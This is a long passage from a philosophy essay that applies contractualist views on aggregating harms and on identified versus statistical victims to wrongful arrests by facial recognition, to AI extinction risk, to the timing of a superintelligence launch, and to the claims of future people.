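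The ex ante explanation is that no road user can object that a higher speed limit is certain to kill him. Each faces a slightly greater risk and gets a faster journey in return. Steuwer adds that road deaths are random in the way that matters to his theory, because nothing about people's lives and actions so far determines who will have the fatal crash. An ex post theorist has more trouble justifying the higher limit, since it is practically certain to kill somebody who would otherwise have lived.

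Speed limits are a fairly easy case, though, because most of the people at risk also drive or ride in cars. Francis's example of in-flight entertainment is harder, because the pollution it causes may kill someone who never flies and so gets nothing in return for the risk. If we are still right to keep the entertainment because its victims are unknown, that would also answer Norcross, whose examples all involve the deaths of unknown people.

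Norcross could reply that the public is right about the screens and merely sentimental about known victims. An ex post theorist could instead trust the reaction to known victims and say the public has been careless about the screens. We can't use the example to settle their dispute, because they disagree about which reaction to trust.

### Is the preference a bias?

Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for a related tendency to help a particular victim more readily than unnamed ones. In one experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants five dollars and invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.17. When the researchers explained the effect to participants first, gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts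 prompted by the statistics stayed about the same.

People might have responded to Rokia's age and story rather than to her being a definite person. An earlier study by Small and Loewenstein (2003) left out such details. Participants could compensate someone who lost money, but they knew nothing about that person. They were more generous when a draw had already determined the loser than when the draw was still to come. Steuwer draws a similar distinction between a victim whose fate is settled and one whose fate is still open.

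The effect looks much weaker in the wider literature. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of about 0.05, which would account for roughly 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. They also reanalysed the combined results and found signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive findings.

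If the effect is that weak, critics can't easily dismiss the philosophers' judgments as a symptom of it, but defenders of the ex ante view can't claim much popular support from it either. The experiments also differ from Francis's case. Donors decide how much of a few dollars to give, whereas in Francis's case we have to choose who lives, and we know how many will die. Someone can think Ted has some special claim without being biased towards a named child, and someone moved by Rokia's story can still save the 800.

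Even a strong effect wouldn't show that the preference was a mistake. People who gave less to Rokia after hearing about the effect may have corrected an error, or they may have talked themselves out of a reasonable response. We can call the preference a bias only if we already believe that known and unknown victims have equal claims, which is in dispute.

### Three victims of a face-matching system

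The same dispute arises over AI systems that make rare but serious mistakes. In an invented example, police forces use a program to match photographs of suspects against photographs of the public, and it leads to 100 wrongful arrests a year. The scores are also invented, and the verdicts are inferences from the rules already described. The program can have three kinds of victim.

- A man whose photograph the program has just matched by mistake, and whom the police are about to arrest.
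- A member of a group of one million people for whom the program is known to make more errors.
- One unknown person among 100 million whose photographs the program searches.

If the 100 arrests could happen to anyone among the 100 million, each person's risk is one in a million. If they all happen within the group of one million, each member's risk is one in ten thousand. The total is the same, but on an ex ante view each group member's claim is 100 times as strong.

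That can change the decision. Suppose a slower version of the program would prevent all the arrests but make thirty million travellers each wait ten minutes at airports. A wrongful arrest scores 10, a little more than a broken arm, and a ten-minute wait scores 0.00005.

When the risk is spread over 100 million people, each person has a claim worth 0.00001. Each wait is a stronger claim than that, so the waits count, and together they outweigh the arrests by 1,500 to 1,000. If the risk instead falls on one million people, each person's claim is worth 0.001. Each wait is worth less than a tenth of that, so the waits no longer count, and we should slow the program down no matter how many travellers there are.

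| View | Risk spread over 100 million | Risk confined to one million |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Avoid the waits | Avoid the waits |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Avoid the waits | Prevent the arrests |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Prevent the arrests | Prevent the arrests |

Francis's rule agrees with the second row, because it also uses expected losses to decide which claims exclude others. The ex post view favors preventing the arrests in both columns, since someone is almost certain to be arrested and a wait is trivial by comparison. Full aggregation ignores how the risk is distributed, unless we give extra weight to fairness. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern worried about this when they compared harm to a poor minority with the same harm spread by chance. The ex ante view gives a reason for their worry even if the group isn't poor, because each member has a larger expected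 loss.

The man about to be arrested has a claim worth 10, which is ten thousand times as strong as a group member's. If the staff could either correct his mistaken match or remove the fault behind the other 100 arrests, an ex ante theorist would say they should help him, even though the group's claims total 1,000. This is Ted's case with smaller stakes. Under Francis's rule, they should remove the fault, because everyone in the group might suffer the same harm as the man.

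On the ex ante view, the strength of people's claims also depends on what the developer knows. Until somebody tests the program on different groups, the best estimate may be that everyone faces a one-in-a-million risk. A company could then keep people's claims weak by not testing. Frick can partly answer this, because he treats victims as unidentifiable only when finding them would be impossible or too costly, and a test of error rates may be cheap. Steuwer answers it more directly. He thinks an act must be justifiable to the people it affects, whether or not the agent has identified them, so group members who really face a higher risk have stronger claims even before anyone measures it.

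### When a victim becomes identifiable

Records of AI harms mostly cover victims whom somebody has already found. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, had added 279 incidents since the start of that year. The database relies on journalists, so it over-represents attention-grabbing cases. It also misses harms that aren't separate events, such as the effects of relying too much on AI in education. A regulator who used it to set priorities would probably favour victims with a name and a story. In the philosophers' cases, identified victims have priority because we can still help them, but most of the victims in the database became known only after the harm was done, when it was too late to rescue them.

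In August 2025, The New York Times reported that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams in April for an offence committed in Manhattan two months earlier. Facial recognition software had returned his photograph as a possible match for a man in a grainy video, and the complainant then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

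When the police adopted the software, Williams was just one of the unknown people whose photographs it could search, and on an ex ante view his claim against its use was weak. He became identifiable when the software returned his picture, some time before the arrest. From then on the police knew whom a mistake would harm, though they didn't know they were making one. His claim to a careful check was now much stronger, and comparing his height with the description would have taken them a few minutes.

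## Does refusing to add lower the priority of human extinction from AI?

If AI killed everyone, the victims would include every person alive, so we could list them in advance. Extinction therefore avoids the puzzle about unknown victims. But a single decision may lower the risk only slightly, and then each of the eight billion people it protects has only a slight claim to that protection. This problem arises even if we set aside everyone not yet born.

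### Ten patients or a hundred million citizens

In Curran's case Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist named Arthur can either treat ten dying patients, who will then almost certainly live, or fund research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe killing all 100 million citizens of a country. The research saves fifty people in expectation.

If a death again scores 100, each patient's claim is worth almost 100 and each citizen's is worth 0.00005. The citizens' claims total 5,000 and the patients' claims total 1,000, so a full aggregationist funds the research.

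Curran tests four other views, each of which combines non-aggregation or limited aggregation with the ex ante or ex post view. She argues that all four require Arthur to treat the patients. The simplest, ex ante non-aggregation, compares one patient with one citizen at a time. The treatment raises the patient's chance of survival from zero to nearly one, while the research raises each citizen's by one in two million.

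An ex ante theorist who accepts limited aggregation must decide whether a citizen's claim is serious enough to count. If the cut-off is one tenth, the claim would need a score of 10, and it falls short by a factor of 200,000. But the cut-off was invented, so Curran looks for a reason to exclude such claims. She points out that nobody experiences the sum of a hundred million small improvements in prospects, just as nobody in Late Train suffers the passengers' total delay. She also thinks it disrespectful to weigh such small changes against a dying patient's life. Her most useful argument is the Sacrifice Test, which she develops from Voorhoeve's idea about what a person may refuse to give up. Under this test, a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer the lesser harm to save someone else from the greater.

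### Risky Rescue

Curran applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else can help, and she will probably die if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a vehicle will hit and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If so, a tiny risk of death fails the test, and the citizens' claims count no more against the patients' claims than headaches would.

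Someone suggested to Curran that people might judge differently if Harry had to enter a lottery that carried a small risk of death to save the child. She isn't sure she shares that reaction, and either way she would trust our judgments about everyday risks more.

The example is convincing about Harry, but he is the only person taking a risk. If saving ten children required 100 million people to cross such a road, each with a separate one-in-two-million chance of being hit, about fifty of them would die. Curran doesn't discuss such a case. Any one of them would be wrong to refuse if nobody else were needed, but it is hard to believe that all of them must cross. This seems to justify Lazar's doubt that Voorhoeve's test should always compare one person with one other. An ex ante theorist can reply that no walker has as strong a complaint as a choking child, but the same reasoning favoured saving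 Ted and letting 800 New Yorkers die.

### Why it matters that everyone would die together

An ex post theorist seems better placed to help the citizens, because she counts the harm to whoever will suffer it. Curran agrees that this works if the risks are independent, so that each citizen might die in a separate accident. We should then expect about 100 deaths without the research and about fifty with it. If we rank the citizens from worst-off to best-off in each outcome, as Steuwer suggested, whoever ranks seventy-fifth is almost certain to die without the research and to live with it. There are roughly fifty such claims against ten competing claims, so a limited aggregationist funds the research. A strict non-aggregationist treats one death as tied with another, but Scanlon's tie-breaking argument would favour the fifty.

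The catastrophe, however, is a correlated risk like the one in Steuwer's Gas, so no possible outcome has fifty or a hundred deaths. Every place in the ranking has the same one-in-a-million risk, which the research halves. The ex post claims are therefore exactly as weak as the ex ante ones, so the patients again take priority.

Curran explains the difference by comparing what Arthur could say to the patients in each case. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that fifty other people would have died had he treated them. In Catastrophic Risk, he would have to admit he was almost certain that treating them would have led to no deaths. She adds that mathematical expectations "are not normatively significant in and of themselves", and that they matter when they track what we actually expect to happen.

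Arthur can still point out that the catastrophe, if it came, would kill ten million times as many people as he let die. Someone who gives that difference no weight will find it hard to justify many ordinary precautions. Curran accepts that her result very plausibly applies to work to prevent natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as further evidence that refusing to add is unworkable.

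An ex post theorist could still justify the research by deciding which claims count before discounting them for improbability. Curran replies that the theorist would then have to forbid a flight path that saves many travellers time if it puts one islander at a minute risk of being hit by a falling plane.

Francis and Lazar offer alternatives to full aggregation beyond Curran's four views. Under Francis's rule, a citizen's claim counts because the worst outcome for her is death, even though her claim adds only 0.00005 to the total. The citizens then outweigh the patients by 5,000 to 1,000, and Arthur should fund the research. Lazar's hybrid gives the same answer, since fifty expected deaths override ten. Both verdicts are inferences from these rules. Someone can therefore reject full aggregation and still fund the research, as long as their view doesn't exclude claims for being improbable.

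### Bednets or extinction

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* reaches a conclusion like Curran's about real charities, including the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author assume the ex ante view. They argue that contractualism requires us to prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones, so it should also require us to remove a large risk to a few people rather than tiny risks of the same harm to many. They add that a donation for bednets lowers some people's risk of death by far more than a donation to prevent extinction lowers anyone's.

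They illustrate the second step with Amy, who has an even chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average and helping Amy only half a death, but the authors think Amy's claim probably outweighs the rest. They don't think the larger risk always takes priority, since a contractualist could help a thousand people who each had a 49 per cent risk rather than one person with a 50 per cent risk.

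Commenters on *If contractualism, then AMF* raised a problem for the bednets themselves. Nobody knows beforehand whose life a net will save. If each net has a 0.3 per cent chance of preventing a death, and the chances are independent, then 330 million nets are almost certain to save close to a million people. But on a scale where a death counts as 100, each recipient's claim counts as only 0.3. An ex ante theorist who won't count such small claims against a certain death would apparently have to save one known patient rather than hand out all 330 million nets.

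The main comparison is between bednets and work on extinction, so the ranking of those two could hold despite this objection. But a contractualist donor would first have to look for people in greater danger than a typical net recipient. On the ex post view, the two causes differ greatly, because the nets will save many people, whoever they are, while a small cut in extinction risk will probably save nobody.

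Rethink Priorities also concede that work to prevent extinction from AI "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the risk is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough. The commenters' figure suggests a rough threshold. If we treat all deaths alike, a decision that cut everyone's risk by more than 0.3 percentage points would do more for each person than a net does for its recipient. Rethink Priorities doubt that most people should expect to achieve so much. They say it is common to assume that an effort to prevent extinction might cut the risk by one in 10,000, which is a thirtieth of what the net achieves.

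A claim can also be strong because the harm is worse than death. If we could cut one person's risk of fifty years of torture from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, or another person's risk of death from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, the authors think the first person may have the stronger claim. They raise this in connection with malicious AI, but they expect the chance of such an outcome to be very low. They also think this possibility would sound like a strained reason to give a child with malaria for not helping her.

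### Ten minutes or 146 days

Many people think the danger from AI is far greater than one in a million, so Arthur's case may seem unrepresentative. Curran replies that the citizens' claims are weak because the research makes so little difference to them, which could be true however great the danger was. But she allows that people who face a great danger are badly off in expectation, so we might give extra weight to even a small improvement in their prospects.

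In her reply, the result depends on how much difference a decision can make. She thinks most attempts to help future people make little difference because we have little control over the very far future. That is a good reason to doubt we can do much for people who will live ten thousand years from now, but a weaker one when the danger comes from systems that companies may build within a few years and the people at risk are already alive.

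None of these authors calculates how much life each person would gain from different reductions in risk, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, a round figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reduction as small as Arthur's then gives each person about ten more minutes of life in expectation, and a reduction of one percentage point gives each about 146 days.

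| Cut in everyone's risk | Expected gain per person | Strength of each claim | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 million | 10 minutes | 0.00005 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 days | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 146 days | 1 | 80 million |
| 1 in 10 | 4 years | 10 | 800 million |

With the cut-off of one tenth, a reduction in risk must be at least ten percentage points to count against a certain death, so a reduction of one point is too small. The Sacrifice Test is less strict. Suppose the traffic is so heavy that Harry would have a one in a hundred chance of being killed if he crossed. Crossing would be admirable, but many people would think he is permitted to stay where he is. If they are right, a one-point risk of death counts against a certain death, and 80 million expected lives easily outweigh ten patients.

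The answer is less clear if we describe the same expected loss as time. If Harry could save the child by giving up the last 146 days of a long life, perhaps he ought to. Rethink Priorities' judgment about Amy is also a reason against counting a one-point risk, since they treat a 1% risk of death as too small to count even against a 50% chance of death. But their judgment is hard to accept when many people are at risk. If 200 million people each had a separate 1% risk of death, helping them would save two million lives on average, while helping Amy would save half a life. On balance, a one-point risk of death seems serious enough to count.

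A strict non-aggregationist would still treat the patient, even if the alternative were to save 80 million people in expectation. She might change her mind if extinction were more likely than not, because the patient would then probably die soon after leaving hospital and so have a weaker claim to treatment.

### A donor, a laboratory and a government

The size of the risk still limits how much anyone can reduce it. Nobody can take a full percentage point off a risk of one in a thousand. Estimates of the risk rest on personal judgment, and Rethink Priorities point out that experts disagree massively and that many estimates are quite low. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. In August 2025, Häggström himself judged the risk of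 extinction to be well into double figures. If the risk is 10 per cent, cutting it by one percentage point would remove a tenth of it.

Few donors could do that alone, so Curran's verdict probably holds for most of them if we accept any of her four views. But if 20,000 donors each cut everyone's risk by as much as Arthur would have cut the citizens', and the effects add up, together they would cut it by one percentage point. Each donor, considered separately, ought to treat ten patients instead. They would then save 200,000 patients and give up a reduction in risk that would save 80 million lives in expectation.

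A government could tax the same 20,000 people, spend the money in a single decision and reach the opposite verdict, provided that a one-point claim counts. It is hard to see why it should matter so much whether one government or 20,000 donors decide how to spend the money. Steuwer's example of the Californian counties showed a similar oddity in the ex post view. A contractualist could reply that Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than to single acts. We could then ask what principle all donors should follow, and a citizen could object to one that leaves her risk a full point higher. This reply would help only if enough other donors were likely to follow the principle that passed the test.

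The claims competing for a government's money are also different. Some of its budget pays for treating people who would otherwise die, and their claims are as strong as those of Arthur's patients. Much of the rest pays for small reductions in risk, through safer roads, cleaner air and medical screening. A one-percentage-point reduction in anyone's risk of death is large compared with most of those.

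A laboratory that spends another six months on safety will make its customers wait longer for a product and may lose its investors money, but it will rarely leave dying patients without treatment. Even a person's fairly weak claim to be protected from extinction can therefore be stronger than any individual's claim against the delay.

### When a company creates the danger

Arthur did nothing to put the citizens at risk, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system creates the risk itself. Häggström compares the release to a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

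Just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström wrote that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had even more reason than the driver to hold back. Far more lives were at stake, and nobody could reliably estimate the probability of disaster. Unlike the driver, who had asked his passengers, Altman had asked almost none of the people he might be putting at risk.

Häggström doesn't discuss pairwise comparison, but his example suggests how a non-aggregationist would treat such a company. The passenger's claim against the jump is worth a hundredth of a death. That may be too weak to count against a patient's certain death, but here it only has to outweigh a five-minute delay. Similarly, if a release carries a one-percentage-point risk of killing everyone, and waiting would only inconvenience customers, then each person at risk has a far stronger claim than any customer, and we don't need to multiply by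 eight billion to see this. So someone who refuses to add may rank extinction below other causes when advising a donor and still hold that the company must not release the system.

The answer is less clear for very small risks. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves very serious weight but doesn't call such a risk impermissible for that reason alone. On an ex ante view, each person loses about 21 minutes of expected life. If the AI system were worth more than that to everyone, nobody would have a complaint, just as no child has one against the vaccine.

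But a company will probably release more than one system. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept in return for AI's possible benefits, and he put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If every new model carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. This is the donors' problem in reverse, since an unacceptable series could be made up of releases that each might seem acceptable.

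Häggström also considers whether companies need our consent. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large engineering project, and technological progress would stop. He instead calls for democratic consent from a well-informed public. Scanlon's theory doesn't strictly require that, because it bases right and wrong on what people could reasonably reject, not on what they have agreed to. But if a company never asks, it has to guess what the people it puts at risk stand to gain and lose, and it has an interest in guessing optimistically.

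### Risky surgery

A laboratory might reply that advanced AI would benefit the same people it endangers. Bostrom makes the strongest version of this argument. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. A superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure disease and ageing.

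His simplest model compares launching such a system now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, everyone who survives the launch would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

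Bostrom then allows for delay, which gives researchers time to make the system safer while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In his basic model, it is then best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent and launch. If it started at 50 per cent, this would take a little over nine years. A 19 per cent risk of killing eight billion people amounts to about 1.5 billion deaths on average. The recommended delay is generally longer if we discount the future or assume that extra years matter less to people who already have many, and it can be shorter if we assume that life after the launch would be much better. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards the capability and perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, though he says the analysis doesn't by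 itself support any particular policy.

If his figures were right and everyone stood to gain, an ex ante contractualist would find it hard to object to the launch. An ex post theorist would have little more basis for objecting. She opposed the vaccine because it was almost certain to kill some child, but the launch would kill either everyone or no one, and nobody could complain of being singled out.

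However, the figures are very uncertain, and people may not value extra years as the model assumes. Bostrom himself observes that few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to expose people to a very high risk they never asked to run in order to give them radical life extension.

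### The young and the dying

Bostrom acknowledges that the best time to launch differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worse off favours launching sooner.

Pairwise comparison can lead from this to a much stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. Suppose a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would halve that risk. On Bostrom's optimistic figure, a woman with one year to live can expect 1,120 years if we launch today and one year if we wait. A healthy man of twenty can expect the same 1,120 years if we launch today and about 1,260 if we wait, ignoring the small chance that he dies in the meantime. If we wait, she loses about 1,119 years and he gains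 about 140. If only the strongest claim matters, we should launch today for her sake, even if billions of people are in his position.

This is an unexpected result for a view that is supposed to protect individuals from large totals. With these numbers, limited aggregation avoids it, because his claim is about an eighth as strong as hers and so counts under a cut-off of one tenth. But if waiting reduced the risk only to 15 per cent, he would gain about 70 years, his claim would be too weak to count, and the dying would again take priority.

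The young man has a better reply than the one based on the cut-off. He could surely refuse an extra five-percentage-point risk of death to save a stranger, so his claim counts in both cases under the Sacrifice Test. Launching early would also endanger him, while waiting would only fail to rescue her from an illness that nobody caused. In Bostrom's analogy, the patient who takes the risk is the one who needs the operation, but an early launch would also put healthy people at risk.

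It also matters who is dying. A child with a fatal illness will have had less life than almost anyone, but a dying woman of ninety has already had more life than the young man can be sure of. Some people believe extra years matter much less after about seventy, which would weaken her claim to an early launch. Bostrom rejects this, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

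In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says that he doesn't endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Even a vote would not settle the matter for a contractualist. The outvoted minority might be dying people who wanted an earlier launch, or young people who wanted a later one, and each of them could ask for a better justification than the number of people who had voted the other way.

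## What changes when future people are counted?

If humanity survives, a great many people may live after us, and someone who adds up harms without limit will count the loss of their lives too. The deaths of the eight billion people alive today would then be a tiny part of the total loss from extinction. This is the main reason longtermists, who think improving the far future is one of our most important moral tasks, rank extinction so far above other disasters.

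The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have made a well-known case for longtermism. Curran reports that they put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more on a very conservative calculation, and think at least one quadrillion would be more reasonable. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper bases the lower figure on a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. Those ten million centuries would contain 100 quadrillion lives, and a thousandth of that is 100 trillion.

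If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, a policy that cut the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 living people in expectation and make possible 100 million future lives. By the same arithmetic, a full aggregationist should let ten patients die to reduce that probability by anything more than one in ten trillion. These calculations rest on the assumptions that surviving the present danger secures the whole expected future and that missing out on a life is as bad as losing one. Curran thinks the philosopher David Thorstad has argued convincingly that preventing such catastrophes is worth far less than longtermists might claim. But even if the 100 trillion figure were a thousand times too high, future people would still outnumber the living by about twelve to one.

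Critics of adding can reply that people who never exist have no claims, or that future people have claims but very weak ones.

### Who could complain of never being born?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong.

1. It would prevent a great many people from being born.
2. It would destroy rational life and civilisation.
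3. It would cause living people pain or an early death.
4. It would cause living people psychological distress.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. To decide whether someone could reject a principle, we consider what that person would have to bear if we followed it. If a principle allows us not to create someone and we don't, that person never exists and has nothing to bear. The loss of civilisation isn't a burden on any particular person either. A composer might object that extinction would make her work pointless, but that is a complaint about its effect on her, so it counts as part of the distress.

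In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines an AI system far more intelligent than us that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is bad only if the process of dying out is bad, so they would have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. Torres counts Scanlon's contractualism among these views and cites Finneron-Burns, who accepts that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on living people.

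Many readers will find this too lenient. But if possible people could complain of not being created, a couple who decided not to have a child would owe that possible child a justification, which is also hard to believe.

Finneron-Burns's argument applies only to people who never exist. If AI left our descendants alive but miserable, they would exist and could object, and the argument would not weaken their claims.

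### Full claims and very little influence

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, is willing to grant that we benefit people by bringing them into existence. He thinks this benefit is smaller than escaping extreme poverty, so critics of adding may still put poverty first. He compares humanity's survival to a foundation in an example where Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can either save one life or set up the foundation, which will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over several centuries. Longtermists should favour the foundation, whereas critics of adding would save the life.

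The comparison is doubtful. If existence is a benefit, it seems to be a very large one, since it includes everything good in a person's life. Heikkinen could answer that people who never exist aren't badly off without it, but then he would be relying on much the same thought as Finneron-Burns.

In her chapter on future people, Curran assumes that their complaints are just like ours and that the number of people who will ever live is fixed. She also sets aside the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who is born. People with lives worth living can hardly say that a policy made them worse off if they wouldn't have existed without it.

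In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or cure one patient who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 people in expectation, but if a claim to be saved from certain death scores 100, each person's claim to the pill scores only 0.005. As in Arthur's choice between ten patients and AI research, an ex ante contractualist cures the patient, and so does an ex post contractualist if either everyone or no one would fall ill.

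Curran thinks most attempts to help people in the far future resemble the pill, because we have so little control over what happens then.

This argument is independent of Finneron-Burns's. Say a faulty AI system will flood a city in 300 years, and the only available repair has a one-in-a-million chance of working. The city's future residents will exist whether or not we attempt the repair, so Finneron-Burns's argument gives us no reason to discount their claims, but the low chance of success makes each claim to the repair tiny. In Torres's example, a superintelligence talks humanity out of having children. Even if we were certain we could stop it, the people who would never be born would have no complaint if we did nothing.

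A longtermist might reply that preventing extinction this century doesn't require much control over the far future, because we only have to survive and our descendants can look after themselves. This is reasonable for the next few generations. A government that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points might improve those generations' chances of existing by nearly as much as it improved our chances of survival.

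But most of the 100 trillion would be very unlikely to exist anyway. On the summary's figures, the chance that anybody will be alive near the end of the billion years is only one in a thousand. If a whole life also scores 100, even a policy that turned certain extinction this century into certain survival would give each person living near the end of that period a claim of about 0.1. A claim needs to reach 10 to count against a death, so a limited aggregationist who discounts claims for improbability would leave out nearly all of the 100 trillion.

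Francis's rule doesn't exclude claims because they are improbable. If someone who accepts his rule also thinks that possible people have a claim to exist as strong as our claim not to die, the 100 trillion possible people count in full. That person would probably need Finneron-Burns's argument to avoid the longtermist's conclusion.

Curran also mentions ways that may help the far future more reliably: leaving money in trust, and funding research, health and literacy to speed up progress. But if progress came five years early, each later person would probably be only slightly better off, so their claims would still be weak.

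### A city below a volcano

Curran considers whether her argument would also rule out government preparation for natural disasters. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million residents of a city. A government can either remove the danger with an engineering project or pay for treatment that would save one man, Donald. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but the residents will live or die together, so contractualism seems to favour Donald on both the ex ante and the ex post view. She agrees that this is hard to accept.

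One of her solutions is for an ex post theorist to assess a programme of projects as a whole. A single project will probably save nobody, but 10,000 similar projects, each protecting a different city from an independent risk, would have a more than 99 per cent chance of saving at least one city. The government could then tell the 10,000 patients it had left untreated that far more people would almost certainly have died otherwise. Curran doubts that this would justify work on far-future catastrophes, because each project makes so little difference that a programme would need an impractical number of them.

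The solution has problems even in the volcano case. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving anyone would still fail on a strict view, although Curran thinks limited aggregation could help. A useless project could also count as justified because it belongs to a programme that would be justifiable without it.

Her other solution is to look further ahead. We know that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work, and we are more likely to need them over a longer period, but a longer period doesn't make us more confident that an attempt to shape the far future will succeed. Curran puts AI with the far-future catastrophes, but a system that companies might build within a few decades seems to fall somewhere in between. The danger may be near, like that of an active volcano, but nobody has a safety method as well tested as an evacuation plan.

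### Reasons to preserve humanity itself

Contractualists can also accept Finneron-Burns's conclusion and still want humanity to continue. Scanlon's theory covers what we owe to each other, and he allows that morality in a broader sense includes more. We may have good reason not to cut down an ancient forest, for example, even if nobody could complain of its loss.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. We might want as many happy lives as possible, or we might think humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response is to sustain it. The second reason is a form of what Mogensen describes as conserving existing things of value in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

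The two reasons differ in how much the number of future people matters. If we want as many happy lives as possible, a future with a quadrillion people is ten times as good as one with 100 trillion, other things equal. If we want humanity to continue, either future may be enough. On the second reason, extinction can therefore be a special loss without being trillions of times worse than a single death.

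It is less clear what would have to survive. *'Humanity'* notes that Frick raises this question without answering it. According to Torres, Greaves and MacAskill count our descendants as human, even if they aren't biological, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. A superintelligence that counted as human under this definition could kill everyone alive without causing human extinction. The victims would have the same complaint whether or not their deaths counted as extinction.

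The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A contractualist can accept these reasons more easily, since they belong to particular people. But Handfield also thinks that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species sooner.

Impersonal reasons may not help a donor much. If she owes a dying patient treatment, she wrongs him by funding AI research instead, and Scanlon generally puts what we owe people ahead of other values. Frick is more willing to let other considerations outweigh a person's claim, and so avoids abandoning the 800 New Yorkers for Ted.

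In another of Heikkinen's examples, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, a charity that would make a real difference to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research has a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks critics of aggregation should favour GiveDirectly. To keep that verdict compatible with a view like Frick's, he stipulates that the research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. Longtermists think such research often is, so Frick might have to side with them if he accepted their figures.

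### Are the stakes too large to ignore?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake. Most of us think lying is wrong, for instance, but not when a lie to a murderer would save ten lives. Heikkinen points out that in such cases each person we save has at least as strong a claim as the person we wrong. The argument is much less convincing if we let someone die to prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, even though the total harm from broken nails could be as large as we like.

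A longtermist can fairly answer that people would lose their lives in an extinction, which is a far greater harm than losing their nails. Heikkinen then has to say, as Curran does, that a tiny chance of saving a life is too slight to count, but Francis and Lazar have given good reasons to doubt that.

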